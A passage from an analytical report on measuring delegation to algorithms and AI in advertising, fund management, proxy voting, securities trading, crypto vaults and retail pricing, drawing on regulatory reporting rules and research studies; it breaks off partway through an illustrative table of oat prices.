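Legal pressure later led Meta to change how it delivers ads for housing, jobs and credit. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) studied education ads, which those changes did not cover. It paired for-profit college ads with public college ads and aimed both at the same audience. Meta's system showed the for-profit ads to a larger share of Black users. These audits measure only who saw the ads, because outsiders cannot examine the model that selected the viewers. They are strong evidence that the platform shapes the audience, but they do not show how large the effect is across all advertising. According to PPC Land, advertisers commonly complain of a milder version, in which campaigns aimed at clicks drift towards older people, who click more, whatever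 the advertiser intended.

### Whether being able to stop is enough

There is a good argument against treating advertising budgets spent by software as strong evidence of autonomous economic agency. The software performs a narrow task for companies that decide how much to spend and can pause a campaign at any time. It cannot move the budget to another purpose or keep the profits. Budgets also tend to limit the damage when the software fails. In April 2024, a fault at Meta used up daily budgets within hours in thousands of accounts. Many advertisers had no time to react, but the daily budget still capped their losses that day.

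This argument is weak because some advertisers have almost no power left except to stop, and stopping is expensive. Podnews reports WARC's forecast that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta will take 59.7% of advertising spending outside China in 2026. Ten companies already take 84.1% of US internet advertising revenue. A small food business that leaves Meta loses access to people its competitors can still reach, and if it moves to Google, it will find a similar automated product. Gartner (2026), a research firm, expects that by 2028 more than 70% of world advertising spending will go through self-serve platforms where AI materially influences buying, cost and results.

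Advertisers can do much more when they can inspect individual purchases. ANA reports that Kimberly-Clark, which makes tissues and nappies, used records of each ad view to pay 31.4% less for views that met the standard. Its software still placed the bids, but staff could see what it had bought and change its instructions. By the tests of effective control, an Advantage+ customer can easily revoke the software's authority but is poorly placed to judge its decisions or leave without serious loss. The couple can stop spending their $400 a month at any time, but until they do, Meta's system decides who sees their granola ads.

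## Measuring capital managed by rules and algorithms

The granola couple's software spends $400 a month on ads, but their robo-adviser manages $180,000. Across the economy, people also entrust far more money to fixed rules and software for investing than for spending. Anyone counting these assets has to identify investors who copy an index without calling themselves index funds, and avoid counting the same money twice when one product invests through another. Shares also carry votes, and whoever casts them may be neither the investor nor the software that bought the shares.

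### How four products decide what to buy

An index fund buys shares in the companies on a published list. Most lists weight each company by its free float, the market value of the shares that the public can trade. If the companies on a list have a combined free float of $50 trillion, a $50 billion fund that copies the list owns 0.1% of each company's tradable shares. When a share price doubles, the fund's holding also doubles in value, so the fund trades mainly when the list changes or investors add or withdraw money.

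People write the rules for these lists, and some rules reflect strong opinions. On episode 322 of the investment podcast *Rational Reminder*, the economist Marco Sammon gave the example of a fund that holds the 100 most profitable companies in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies. Robertson (2018), in *Passive in Name Only*, calls it a pervasive misunderstanding that stock indices are passive in a meaningful sense. Somebody also has to choose which list a fund tracks, and there are many to choose from. *The Global Rise of Index-Based Ownership of Firms* (Becker, Fahlenbrach and Mahdikhani, 2026) points out that a fund holding shares in Siemens could be tracking any of hundreds of indices.

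A target-date fund is designed for people who plan to retire around a given year. It starts mostly in shares and moves towards bonds on a schedule called a glide path, for example from 90% shares to 50% over 25 years. Staff at the fund company set the glide path and pick the underlying funds. The saver picks the year, though savers whose employer made the fund the default may have chosen nothing.

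A robo-adviser's software rebalances the client's funds when price changes move the mix away from its target, but people at the company designed the possible mixes and wrote the questionnaire, which asks about age, income and attitude to losses. If the couple tick "I would hold on" instead of "I would sell some" and the software puts 80% of their money in shares instead of 60%, their answer has moved an extra $36,000 into shares.

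A quantitative fund leaves more to the software. A model forecasts the return on each security from data such as prices and company accounts, and the software then searches for the portfolio with the highest expected return for a given level of risk. If the model forecasts a return of 10% from a brewer and 8% from a grocer, the fund may still buy more of the grocer's shares because the brewer's tend to fall when the fund's other holdings fall. Researchers choose the data, design the model, set the risk limits and decide when to switch it off.

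| Product | What people choose | What the software chooses | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | The index and its rules | Almost nothing | 1 |
| Target-date fund | Retirement year, glide path, underlying funds | Almost nothing | 1 |
| Robo-adviser | Questions, answers, possible mixes | When to rebalance, and sometimes what to sell to save tax | 1 or 2 |
| Quantitative fund | Data, model, risk limits | Which securities to hold, and how much of each | 2 |

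### What index funds hold

The Investment Company Institute (ICI), the US fund industry's trade body, publishes the clearest figures. According to its *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026), US index funds held $21.88 trillion at the end of June and actively managed funds held $18.83 trillion. Index funds held 53.7% of the combined total, up from 19% at the end of 2010. In June 2026, their share ranged from 63.8% among funds that buy US stocks to 38.2% among bond funds.

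Index funds had held $19.1 trillion six months earlier, so their assets grew by about $2.8 trillion. Investors added $96 billion in May and $119 billion in June. At that pace, six months of new money would account for only about $650 billion of the increase, and rising prices probably explain most of the rest. The total value of rule-managed assets can therefore grow quickly without anyone deciding to delegate more.

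Index funds that invest in US shares owned 19% of the US stock market at the end of 2025, according to ICI's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* (2026). Actively managed funds owned another 11%. The rest belonged to other investors, including individuals, pension funds, hedge funds and insurers.

The other three products are harder to separate in official data. ICI's monthly figures leave out funds that invest mainly in other mutual funds, as many target-date funds do. Workplace pensions also use target-date products that are not registered funds. US robo-advisers report their total assets to regulators, but a firm that offers both human and automated advice may report the assets from both together. ICI classes quantitative funds as active because they do not track an index, so the $18.83 trillion includes some money for which no person picks the shares.

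### Index investors outside index funds

Some investors copy an index themselves. Sammon describes how Utah's public pension fund holds the thousand companies in the Russell 1000 and adds or drops a company when the index does. His own robo-adviser also copies an index for him. An active manager with $100 billion but good ideas for only half of it may keep the rest invested close to the index, which is known as closet indexing.

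Chinco and Sammon (2024), in *The passive ownership share is double what you think it is*, estimated the size of this whole group from its trades. When a company joins an index, everyone who tracks the index has to buy its shares. To match the index exactly, they buy in the closing auction, which sets the day's final price. This gives a simple equation:

money tracking the index = value of the company's shares traded ÷ the company's weight in the index.

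Suppose a company joins an index with a weight of 0.1%, and $6 billion of its shares change hands in the closing auction. If this trading came from trackers putting 0.1% of their money into the company, they manage about $6 trillion. At a weight of 0.08%, the same trading would imply $7.5 trillion, so small errors in the weight matter. Chinco and Sammon used only indices for which they had precise weights: the S&P 500 and 400, the Russell 1000 and 2000, and the Nasdaq-100.

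Alex Chinco and Marco Sammon estimated that passive investors held 33.5% of the US stock market in 2021, when index funds held 16%. Sammon says that adding the indices Vanguard's funds follow would raise the estimate to 38.5%.

The investment writer Klement thinks the method overestimates trackers' share of the market, because active funds also like to trade at the close, when it is easiest to find a buyer or seller. Some active funds also have to sell any company that leaves their index. Sammon replies that several companies often join or leave an index on the same day, and each one gives a separate estimate. For the S&P 500, these estimates put trackers' share at 17%, give or take about 0.8 percentage points. Active managers who were picking shares on their merits would be unlikely to trade all these companies in proportion to their index weights.

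That reply is weaker against a point in *The Passive-Ownership Share Is Double What You Think It Is* (Loualiche, 2023), a conference discussion of the study. Traders may pass the same shares back and forth during the day, so volume can exceed what the trackers finally bought. If dealers' trades rose in proportion to trackers' demand, every estimate would be too high by the same factor, and the estimates would still match one another. If a quarter of the volume came from such dealing, the true share would be about 25%.

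Becker and colleagues looked at holdings instead. A fund that copies a standard index owns about the same percentage of every company in it, so they measured how much that percentage varied across each fund's holdings. They also checked how much the fund traded, whether it changed all its positions in proportion, how many securities it held, and whether its name or description mentioned an index. Their classification agreed with that of the research company Morningstar for 95.7% of quarterly fund records. They found that index investors' share of the world's stock market rose from 3.0% in early 2004 to 16.9% at the end of 2023.

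In the United States, almost all of the growth came from funds that openly track an index. In Europe and Asia, closet indexing grew by a similar amount, so a count that relies on funds' labels would miss much more there. Holdings data can also miss indexing, because an adviser who copies the S&P 500 for one client and the Nasdaq-100 for another may file one combined list that matches neither index.

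### How to avoid counting the same $100 twice

If the couple give their robo-adviser another $100 and it buys index funds with the money, the robo-adviser and the fund company each report $100 under management. Adding the reports gives $200, although there is only $100 of shares and bonds. Leaving out all robo-advisers would fix this case, but it would miss the money if the robo-adviser bought the shares directly.

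| What the robo-adviser buys | Its own report | Fund company's report | Simple sum | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index funds | $100 | $100 | $200 | $100 |
| Half index funds, half shares | $100 | $50 | $150 | $100 |
| Shares that copy an index | $100 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Official totals can have the same problem. ICI's headline figure of $45.1 trillion for all US funds at the end of 2025 includes mutual funds' holdings of other kinds of fund.

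A sound count would take four steps.

1. List the pools of assets on a single date: index funds, target-date funds, robo-advised accounts, quantitative funds, and the portfolios in which pension funds and insurers copy an index themselves.
2. Code each decision by its level of delegation. The couple's $100 involves two decisions, because the robo-adviser chose the mix and the index fund chose the shares.
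3. Trace each pool to the shares and bonds it finally holds, and count each of these once. Where two products share the decisions, file the money under the higher level and note the other.
4. Report a low, middle and high figure, with the assumption behind each.

For US shares, the last step might look like this.

| Bound | What it includes | Share of the US stock market |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Index funds only | 19% |
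| Middle | Index funds and half of the other indexing that Chinco and Sammon found | 28% |
| High | Index funds, all of that other indexing, and trackers of Vanguard's indices | 42% |

The low figure is ICI's for the end of 2025. The other two assume that indexing outside index funds has kept the share of the market it had in 2021, which was 17.5 percentage points (33.5% minus 16%), or 22.5 with Vanguard's indices. The middle figure uses half as a rough allowance for the objections to the method. If index funds still owned 19% of the market in June 2026, their $15.2 trillion in US share funds would imply a market worth about $80 trillion. The three figures would then be about $15 trillion, $22 trillion and $34 trillion.

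These bounds exclude quantitative funds, which don't necessarily follow an index. They also exclude active funds that a target-date fund or robo-adviser holds, even though a rule determined how much money those funds received.

### Funds that say they use AI

ICI would count a fund whose holdings are picked by a language model as active, the same category as funds with human stock-pickers. Marketing is a poor way to identify such a fund, because quantitative funds have long fitted models to data and could truthfully start advertising AI without changing anything they do.

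Counting all assets at firms that "use AI" could overstate how much capital AI controls. In October, J.P. Morgan Asset Management (2026) announced that its subsidiary 55ip plans to offer its tax software inside Claude for Financial Advisors, a version of Anthropic's language model. The software prepares proposals for human advisers weighing the tax effects of changing a client's portfolio. The companies gave no launch date (EconoTimes, *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Plans 55ip Tax Tools for Claude*, 2026). The count would include all the money those advisers manage, although the model would have no authority to invest any of it.

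Charltons Quantum's *Director of Division of Investment Management, United States Securities and Exchange Commission* summarises a February 2026 speech by Brian Daly, who heads the division that oversees funds at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Daly described uneven adoption of AI among funds and advisers, with legal liability a primary concern.

The relevant detail in a fund's disclosures is whether a person or software turns the model's output into trades. If a model ranks 500 companies and a manager picks 40 of them, a person is still choosing. If the fund automatically buys the top 40, it is at level 2. A fund would be at level 3 if a language model received only an instruction such as "Grow this money over ten years" and decided what to research and buy. In most cases, a fund company could make a fund's level clear by publishing how often its managers override the model.

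Claims about results need just as much care. If a language model's training data includes text from 2025, that text covers the market crash of March 2020, so testing how the model would have invested that January proves little. Live results avoid this problem but take years to become convincing. Suppose a fund beats its index by an average of 2 percentage points a year, but the gap typically varies by 4 points from year to year. The average would take about 16 years to reach twice its standard error (how far chance typically moves an average), which is roughly the usual test for ruling out luck.

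### Who votes the shares

An index fund can buy shares by a fixed rule, but the index doesn't specify how to vote those shares, so somebody has to judge questions such as whether to re-elect a director. Funds normally delegate voting to the firm that manages them, which has a legal duty to vote in the interest of the fund's investors.

Index fund managers vote on many proposals, most of them routine. BlackRock, the largest of these managers, says it voted on 154,000 proposals at 16,500 meetings in 2025 for its index portfolios. At ten minutes each, the proposals would take 14 people about a year. ICI reports that US funds supported 92% of management's proposals and 25% of shareholders' proposals in the year to June 2025. Most of management's proposals were uncontested elections of directors or approvals of auditors.

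These votes are concentrated. Lund and Robertson (2023) put the combined stake of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in the average S&P 500 company at 21.9% in 2021. Pass-through voting gives some of that power back to investors. An investor picks a voting policy from a menu, and the manager votes that investor's portion of the fund accordingly. Most who can do this don't:

- At BlackRock, clients with $3.96 trillion of the $8.79 trillion in index share portfolios could take part in the second quarter of 2026. Clients with $923 billion did so, according to BlackRock, or 23% of the eligible money.
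- At Vanguard, investors with $9 billion of the $264 billion in eligible funds took part in the 2025 US voting season, according to Vanguard (2025), or about 3% of the eligible money. The programme is now open to nearly 22 million investors, as Vanguard's *Investor Choice* reports.

Those who do choose have varied views. Vanguard (2025) reported that no policy attracted more than 35% of the investors in its programme. But these investors choose only a general policy, which others apply to thousands of proposals.

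Many managers have relied on proxy advisers, firms that research proposals and recommend how to vote. The SEC's Daly complained in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026) that many managers use these recommendations as a default that takes effort to override. ThinkAdvisor (2025) reports that Glass Lewis, one of the two largest proxy advisers, is ending its standard recommendations, while its bigger rival, ISS, will continue to issue them.

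Daly suggested that some index and quantitative funds need not vote at all, since their strategies do not depend on who runs a company. Abstaining would give other shareholders more voting power. In a company where index funds hold 19% and the founder holds 30%, the founder's share of the votes would rise to 37% if the index funds abstained and everyone else voted. Most managers have not taken up the suggestion. In August, Daly described them as still in "business-as-usual" mode, according to Debevoise's *Director Daly’s Remarks Highlight Division of Investment Management Priorities* (2026).

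Daly also recommended using AI for proxy voting. In his speech, published on CLS Blue Sky Blog as *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*, he imagined an agent that reads hundreds of company documents, compares them with a manager's stated values and recommends votes at almost no cost. He added that people would need to review its output.

### What JPMorgan's AI tool decides

JPMorgan's switch from proxy advisers to its in-house AI platform, Proxy IQ, had become public a day before Daly's speech, through a memo described in *JPMorgan's asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (Saini, 2026).

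Some accounts described this as handing voting decisions to software. The law firm Paul Weiss wrote in *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Severs Ties with ISS and Glass Lewis* that internal AI tools would research companies "and make voting decisions". Torrenzano (2026) wrote in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* that J.P. Morgan would "rely solely" on an in-house replacement.

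J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (April 2026) give people a much larger role. Committees of senior staff approve the voting rules each year. Some rules prescribe a vote in advance, but staff can depart from them if they record why. Votes on executive pay, mergers and contested elections are decided case by case, and may go to portfolio managers and then to a committee. Different teams of managers can vote their clients' shares in the same company in opposite ways. For US companies, the people who decide may use only in-house research, which presumably includes Proxy IQ's output, although the description of the voting process never mentions AI.

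The guidelines also let outside voting services decide some votes, mainly for index portfolios. An outside service may vote a company's shares when only index-tracking portfolios hold them, and one group of index strategies delegates all its voting to an outside service. So JPMorgan may be least likely to use its own judgement when voting for index portfolios, which also need the least human judgement to invest.

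Proxy IQ covers only US companies, and bonds carry no votes, so AI does not vote all of the assets JPMorgan manages, which Paul Weiss puts at about $4 trillion and Torrenzano at more than $7 trillion. Written rules also don't prove that managers think hard about each recommendation. JPMorgan must keep records when its staff depart from the prescribed guidelines, but measuring AI's influence would require knowing how often they depart from Proxy IQ.

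### Whether passive investing is a loss of control

The case against counting index funds as capital under AI control is strong. People chose the rule, anyone can read it, and investors can usually sell within a day. Other traders can also predict what the funds will do, which would be much harder with a system that decided for itself what to buy. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2024) found that the share prices of companies joining the S&P 500 in the 1990s had an average abnormal rise of 7.4%. In the ten years before the study, the rise was below 1%, even though much more money tracked the index. One plausible reason is that traders learned to prepare for the funds' purchases.

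The other view is that index funds show how readily owners stop exercising judgement. Sammon says the Russell indices announce their changes about a month ahead, yet trackers wait for the closing auction on the day the changes take effect, because matching the index matters more to them than getting a better price. Their investors may own shares in thousands of companies they have never heard of, and most leave the voting to someone else. This is often sensible, because an index fund saves its investors a great deal of research and, by Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, looking into a decision is worth little when the delegate usually does well.

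Index funds are good evidence that owners will let others make decisions when a cheap default works well enough, but poor evidence that software has taken over, because most of the discretion has passed to people at index providers and fund managers. Statisticians should therefore report index funds separately from assets for which software exercises discretion. They should also measure voting separately, because control of the votes could change without affecting either total. If the staff who vote about a fifth of the shares in the largest US companies began accepting a model's recommendations without checking them, software would gain power over those companies even though no shares had been sold.

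## Measuring trading done by algorithms and AI systems

Trading volume is a poor guide to how much capital software controls, because a trading firm may sell shares within seconds of buying them, while index funds hold most of theirs for years. A trading firm with $1 billion that turned its capital over five times a day would trade $1.26 trillion in a year of 252 trading days. An index fund with $1 trillion and a yearly turnover of 3% would trade $30 billion. The firm would have a thousandth of the fund's capital but 42 times its volume. It may also hold no shares at the end of each day, and so have none to vote.

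Trading volume gives some indication of influence over prices, because firms that trade constantly help set the prices at which everyone else, including index funds, buys and sells. But it should not be used as a measure of control over capital.

### Who decides and who executes

Suppose a fund manager wants to sell 2 million shares. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so an execution algorithm splits the order into thousands of small ones and spreads them over the day. The algorithm chooses the timing and often the exchange, but the manager chose what to sell and how much. A market-making algorithm decides more, because no person chooses its individual trades. It might offer to buy a share at $10.00 and sell it at $10.01 to earn the one-cent difference, and it adjusts both prices as the market moves.

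The usual statistics count trading by both simple algorithms and AI systems as algorithmic trading. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) sets out the EU definition, which covers any trade in which a computer determines more than where to send the order or how to process it afterwards. Before the rules took effect, a blog article on Finextra, a financial technology site, predicted that almost all the trades regulators saw would be algorithmic, because nearly all traders use simple tools such as the stop order, which sells automatically if the price falls to a set level.

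The definition also leaves out some AI influence. According to ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017), an answer from the EU's securities regulator, software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count as algorithmic trading if the execution is not algorithmic. For example, if a trader buys every share a language model recommends but enters the orders by hand, those trades are not counted.

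### What European transaction reports record

Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, and its companion regulation MiFIR, investment firms report their transactions to regulators. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) sets out the detailed rules. Field 57 of each report identifies the person or algorithm in the firm that made the investment decision, and field 59 identifies the person or algorithm responsible for the execution, such as the choice of trading venue. The stated reason is that either a person or an algorithm may be responsible for market abuse. Firms give each algorithm its own code, which they must use consistently.

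These fields come closest to an official marker of machine decisions because they separate choosing an investment from carrying out the order. The table shows how the rules apply to six cases.

| Case | Investment decision (field 57) | Execution (field 59) |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's trader buys shares for the bank, and an algorithm splits up the order | Person | Algorithm |
| A trading firm's market-making software buys shares for the firm | Algorithm | Algorithm |
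| A robo-adviser's software rebalances a client's portfolio and places the orders | Algorithm | Algorithm |
| A bank's trader follows a language model's tip and places the order by hand | Person | Person |
| A client tells a broker what to buy and exactly how | Blank | "NORE", a default code |
| A client's AI agent picks a share, and the broker's algorithm buys it | Blank | Algorithm |

The last case leaves the most serious gap for anyone tracking AI agents. A firm fills in field 57 only if it is investing its own money or has a client's permission to make investment decisions for them. If the granola couple lived in Europe and let an AI agent pick shares through an ordinary brokerage account, the broker would treat the choice as the couple's own and leave field 57 blank.

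Guidance in Better Regulation's *Block 4* (2016) tells firms that trade with their own money to always fill in field 57, which records who or what made the investment decision, because they are putting that money at risk. Each purchase by a market-making algorithm therefore counts as an investment decision, even if the firm aims to hold nothing at the end of the day. Finextra's *Do you invest or do you execute* finds the distinction between investing and executing unclear for market makers, because their software also trades to correct a position that has grown too large in one direction.

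Regulators could reduce this distortion by measuring how much each algorithm changes its firm's holdings. An algorithm that buys €1 billion of shares in a day and sells €990 million trades €1.99 billion but adds only €10 million to its firm's holdings. Regulators should also report trades with a blank field 57 separately. If algorithms decided €50 of every €100 traded, people decided €20, and the field was blank for the other €30, the algorithms' share would be 50% of all trading but 71% of trading with a named decision-maker.

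Some of the coding depends on judgement. When a person and an algorithm both help execute a trade, the firm decides which is primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. Two firms that trade in the same way could therefore report different codes. The codes also do not distinguish an algorithm that follows fixed rules from a language model. And because each firm assigns its own codes, the reports would not show whether many firms relied on the same AI model.

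Fields 57 and 59 look likely to survive for now. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) recommends merging several overlapping reporting systems into one, and lists some optional fields that regulators could stop prioritising in the meantime. Neither field is on the list, but ESMA has yet to design the merged template. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has proposed that trading venues stop reporting which people made the investment and execution decisions. Katten's *Improving UK transaction reporting FCA consults on streamlined framework* explains that these details are a frequent source of errors. The EU also now requires crypto firms to record the person or algorithm behind each investment decision they make for themselves or for clients who have given them discretion, under rules reproduced in Springlex's *RTS on record keeping*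 (2025).

Data that separate people from algorithms can also show whether the two decide differently. *Human vs. Machine* (Liaudinskas, 2019) used transaction records from the Copenhagen Stock Exchange to study the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. The effect was substantial among professional human day-traders and virtually zero among algorithms. Day-traders on one small exchange are a narrow sample, but the result suggests that replacing people with software can change which shares are sold, even if volume stays the same.

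### Why the published shares disagree

High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading that depends on extreme speed, and firms often hold a position for seconds or less. *SHIFT* (2020), a paper about a market simulator, puts it at 40% of European share trading. The paper also cites a 2013 estimate that all algorithmic trading made up 85% of market volume. Both figures are out of date, but the methods behind such estimates are still relevant.

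A 2014 ESMA study measured high-frequency trading in European shares in two ways. One counted only firms whose main business was high-frequency trading, which gave 24% of the value traded. The other, based on how long orders lasted, counted any firm whose fastest 10% of order changes and cancellations in a share took less than a tenth of a second. This added the fast trading desks of large banks and raised the figure to 43%.

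Another method is the message-to-trade ratio, which divides the number of orders, changes and cancellations a firm sends by the number of trades it makes. Market makers have high ratios because they keep updating their prices. A language model that runs for thirty seconds and then places one order would look like a human trader on either measure of speed.

In US futures markets, traders must label orders as manual or automated. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, used these labels for 2012 to 2014 and found that nearly 80% of trading in currency futures had an automated order on at least one side. This figure is higher than the automated share of orders because it includes trades with only one automated side. If orders were matched at random, automated orders would appear in about 80% of trades while making up only about 55% of all orders, since 1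 − 0.45² is about 0.8.

In a 2020 report, a committee of central banks at the Bank for International Settlements estimated that execution algorithms handled 10% to 20% of spot currency trading, meaning currency bought for immediate delivery. This is much lower than the figure for futures, but the two do not conflict, because the currency figure excludes software that banks and trading firms use to set their own prices.

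### What is known about AI in particular

*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), an exploratory study by the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, describes AI at every stage of trading, from research to the processing of completed trades. But the AFM wants regulators to set accountability standards "before AI trading agents are deployed at scale", which implies it does not think this has happened yet. It also lists "AI-washing", or exaggerated claims about AI, among the risks to investors, which is another reason not to rely on marketing to identify AI funds.

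In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey covered all of finance, so the share in trading may differ, and AI models have improved a great deal since then. Also in 2024, the International Monetary Fund reported that AI-driven exchange-traded funds (ETFs) replaced their holdings about once a month, while most actively managed equity ETFs took more than a year. If AI funds keep trading at that pace, their share of trading volume will be many times their share of assets.

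Contests show more clearly what language models do with money, because the organiser knows which model controls each account. In Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1 in October and November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for just over two weeks. They had the same instructions and market data, and each chose what to trade, whether to bet on prices rising or falling, and how much to borrow. Alibaba's Qwen gained about 22% and DeepSeek about 5%. The models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI lost between about 31% and 63%. Together, the six accounts lost more than a quarter of their money.

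The ranking is weak evidence of skill, because some model would have come first even if all six had traded at random, and borrowing magnified every gain and loss. Newer models have also long since replaced all six. The contest does show that a language model can run a trading account without a person approving each trade. This is about level 2 on the delegation scale, since people set the model's goal and the investments it could choose from.

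### Automated vaults on public blockchains

Vaults are a small but unusually visible case of delegated trading. A vault is a pool of cryptocurrency run through a program on a blockchain. A manager or software controls how the money is used, and depositors share the gains and losses. At the end of October 2026, the tracker ASPERN covered 3,884 vaults holding $11.84 billion.

| Group | Vaults | Money held | Average per vault |
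|---|---|---|---|
| Automated execution observed, nothing declared | 344 | $4.49 billion | $13 million |
| Declared as run by software, or on a platform built for it | 2,266 | $927,400 | $409 |

The second group makes up 58% of the vaults but holds less than 0.01% of the money, so the share that declared software runs depends on whether one counts vaults or capital.

ASPERN's *Methodology*, which predates these figures, describes three kinds of evidence that software runs a vault. The strongest is membership of a platform that exists for automated strategies. The second is the timing of trades, such as trading evenly through the night, at a pace no person could sustain, or exactly on the hour. The weakest is the vault's name. The $4.49 billion presumably rests mainly on timing, so "automated" means that the trades look as if a machine placed them. A level 1 script that rebalances a vault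 at midnight would count as automated, even if a person chose every investment. ASPERN could miss software that trades only once a month, because there would be too few trades to judge.

The results also depend heavily on how vaults are categorized. ASPERN's *The independent record of which machines can actually manage money*, an earlier version of the site, classed 67 of 628 vaults as managed by agents. These vaults held $44.08 million, or 1.1% of the money tracked. By October, vaults with signs of automated execution held 38%. ASPERN had expanded its coverage about sixfold and changed its categories, so the increase is not evidence of growth.

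None of these figures measures AI alone. ASPERN's *Agent-managed vaults* explains that none of 632 vaults named the AI model it used, and that timing cannot reveal which model a vault used. Knowing who can move the money would be more useful for judging effective control. ASPERN had already examined this for 502 vaults and found that 105, together holding $1.80 billion, were each controlled by a single key with no guardian. The blockchain does not show whether a person or a program holds each key.

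### What can go wrong when machines trade together

When many traders hold the same position, a sharp price move against them could force many of them to close it at once, which would push the price further. On ASPERN's earlier site, 19 vaults had $7.68 million in positions on the cryptocurrency Monero, with 99% of it betting in the same direction. These positions made up 12.8% of all open positions in Monero on the trading platform.

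The best-known failure of this general kind is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced how it unfolded:

1. A fund company decided to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling prices. The market was already nervous and there were fewer buyers than usual.
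2. Its execution algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts, then began selling them quickly to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
4. The algorithm treated this volume as a sign of a busy market and sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.
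5. The futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, after which futures prices stabilised and began to recover. In the stock market, many traders had withdrawn, and some shares briefly changed hands for a penny.

An example shows the mistake in the second step. The algorithm aims to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, so if 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, it aims to sell 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until a minute's volume reaches 30,000, it aims to sell 2,700, even though no new long-term buyer has arrived.

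The official account is incomplete. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016. The sale at the centre of the official account involved very little machine discretion, because people chose what to sell and how much, and the algorithm followed a simple rule. A European transaction report would list a person in field 57 and an algorithm in field 59, so a count of machine investment decisions would have missed the fund company's part in the crash.

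## Finding how many prices are set by algorithms

European trading firms have to report whether a person or an algorithm made each investment decision. Shops, landlords and airlines generally don't report this for their prices, so researchers infer software use from how prices move, or learn about it from surveys and lawsuits. The figures range from 2.4% of Amazon sellers in one sample to an alleged 90% of one class of US apartments, but neither is a share of prices.

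### What people still set

Pricing software comes in three main types, though many products combine them. The simplest follows a rival's price. *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) describes a tool that users can set to price €5 above the cheapest competitor, as long as that price is at least €5 above cost. In the experiment in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), participants chose a starting price and then told the software what to do when they held the "Buy Box" and when they did not. On Amazon, this is the panel with the purchase button, which shows one seller's offer at a time.

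A second type forecasts demand. The OECD's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition in G7 Jurisdictions* (2025) describes systems that combine data on prices, sales, stock and customers' sensitivity to price, then apply the price that best serves the company's goal. If a hotel's software forecasts that it will fill 38 rooms at $120 or 30 rooms at $150, it sets the price at $120, because that brings in $4,560 in revenue rather than $4,500.

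The third type learns from results. It might charge $150 on a few Saturdays to test how guests and rival hotels react, then repeat whichever price earned the most.

| Type | What the software chooses | What a person sets | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows rivals | Nothing beyond the rule | Which rivals, the gap, lowest and highest price | 1 |
| Forecasts demand | The price with the best predicted result | Goal, data, limits | 2 |
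| Learns from results | Which prices to try and which to keep | Goal, and usually limits | 2 |

Calzolari and Hanspach examined 185 tools that can change prices without anyone's approval. Suppliers said that 55% of the tools used AI, 40% learned about demand and 27% were self-learning. These percentages are based on advertising, and they give a tool with ten customers the same weight as one with ten thousand. The study is better evidence of how little pricing software costs than of how widely it is used. Among tools with published fees, the median monthly fee for a small shop was €197 for those priced in euros and $75 for those priced in dollars. Amazon offers its sellers a rule-based tool for free.

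### Spotting software from prices

Software can change prices more often than a person would, and if it follows a rival's price, the two prices move together. Chen, Mislove and Wilson looked for both signs of algorithmic pricing in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*. They recorded sellers' prices for 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes over about four months in 2014 and 2015. For each seller of each product, they calculated a rank correlation with the lowest rival price, the second-lowest price and Amazon's own price. A rank correlation is 1 if two prices always rise and fall together, even if by different amounts, and around 0 if they are unrelated. They flagged sellers with a correlation of at least 0.7 and at least 20 price changes.

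This method flagged 543 sellers, 2.4% of all sellers in the data but 38% of those who had changed any one product's price at least 20 times. With a threshold of 10 changes, the number rose to 918. The flagged sellers had received far more customer feedback than the others, so they probably accounted for much more than 2.4% of sales.

Calzolari and Hanspach restate the result as roughly 30% of prices. That figure probably comes from the 513 products, or 31%, that had at least one flagged seller. A product counts in full even if only one of its 20 sellers was flagged, so the share of prices set by software would be much lower.

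Chen and colleagues had no list of sellers known to use software, so they could not check whether the sellers they flagged used it. An example shows how such a test can go wrong. Suppose four shops sell the same sack of oats online, and a researcher records their prices and a large rival's price at noon each day for ten days. She flags a shop if it changes its price at least five times and its prices have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with the large rival's.

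| Day | Large rival | Shop A | Shop B | Shop C | Shop D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14.00 | $13.95 | $14.00 | $15.00 | $14.30 |
| 2 | $13.50 | $13.45 | $13.50 | $15.00 | $14.10 |
| 3 | $13.80 | $13.75 | $13.80 | $15.00 | $14.50 |
| 4 | $13.20 | $13.15 | $13.20 | $15.00 | $14.40 |
| 5 | $13.60 | $13.55 | $13.20 | $15.00 | $14.80 |
| 6 | $14.10 | $14.05 | $14.10 | $14.50 | $14.20 |
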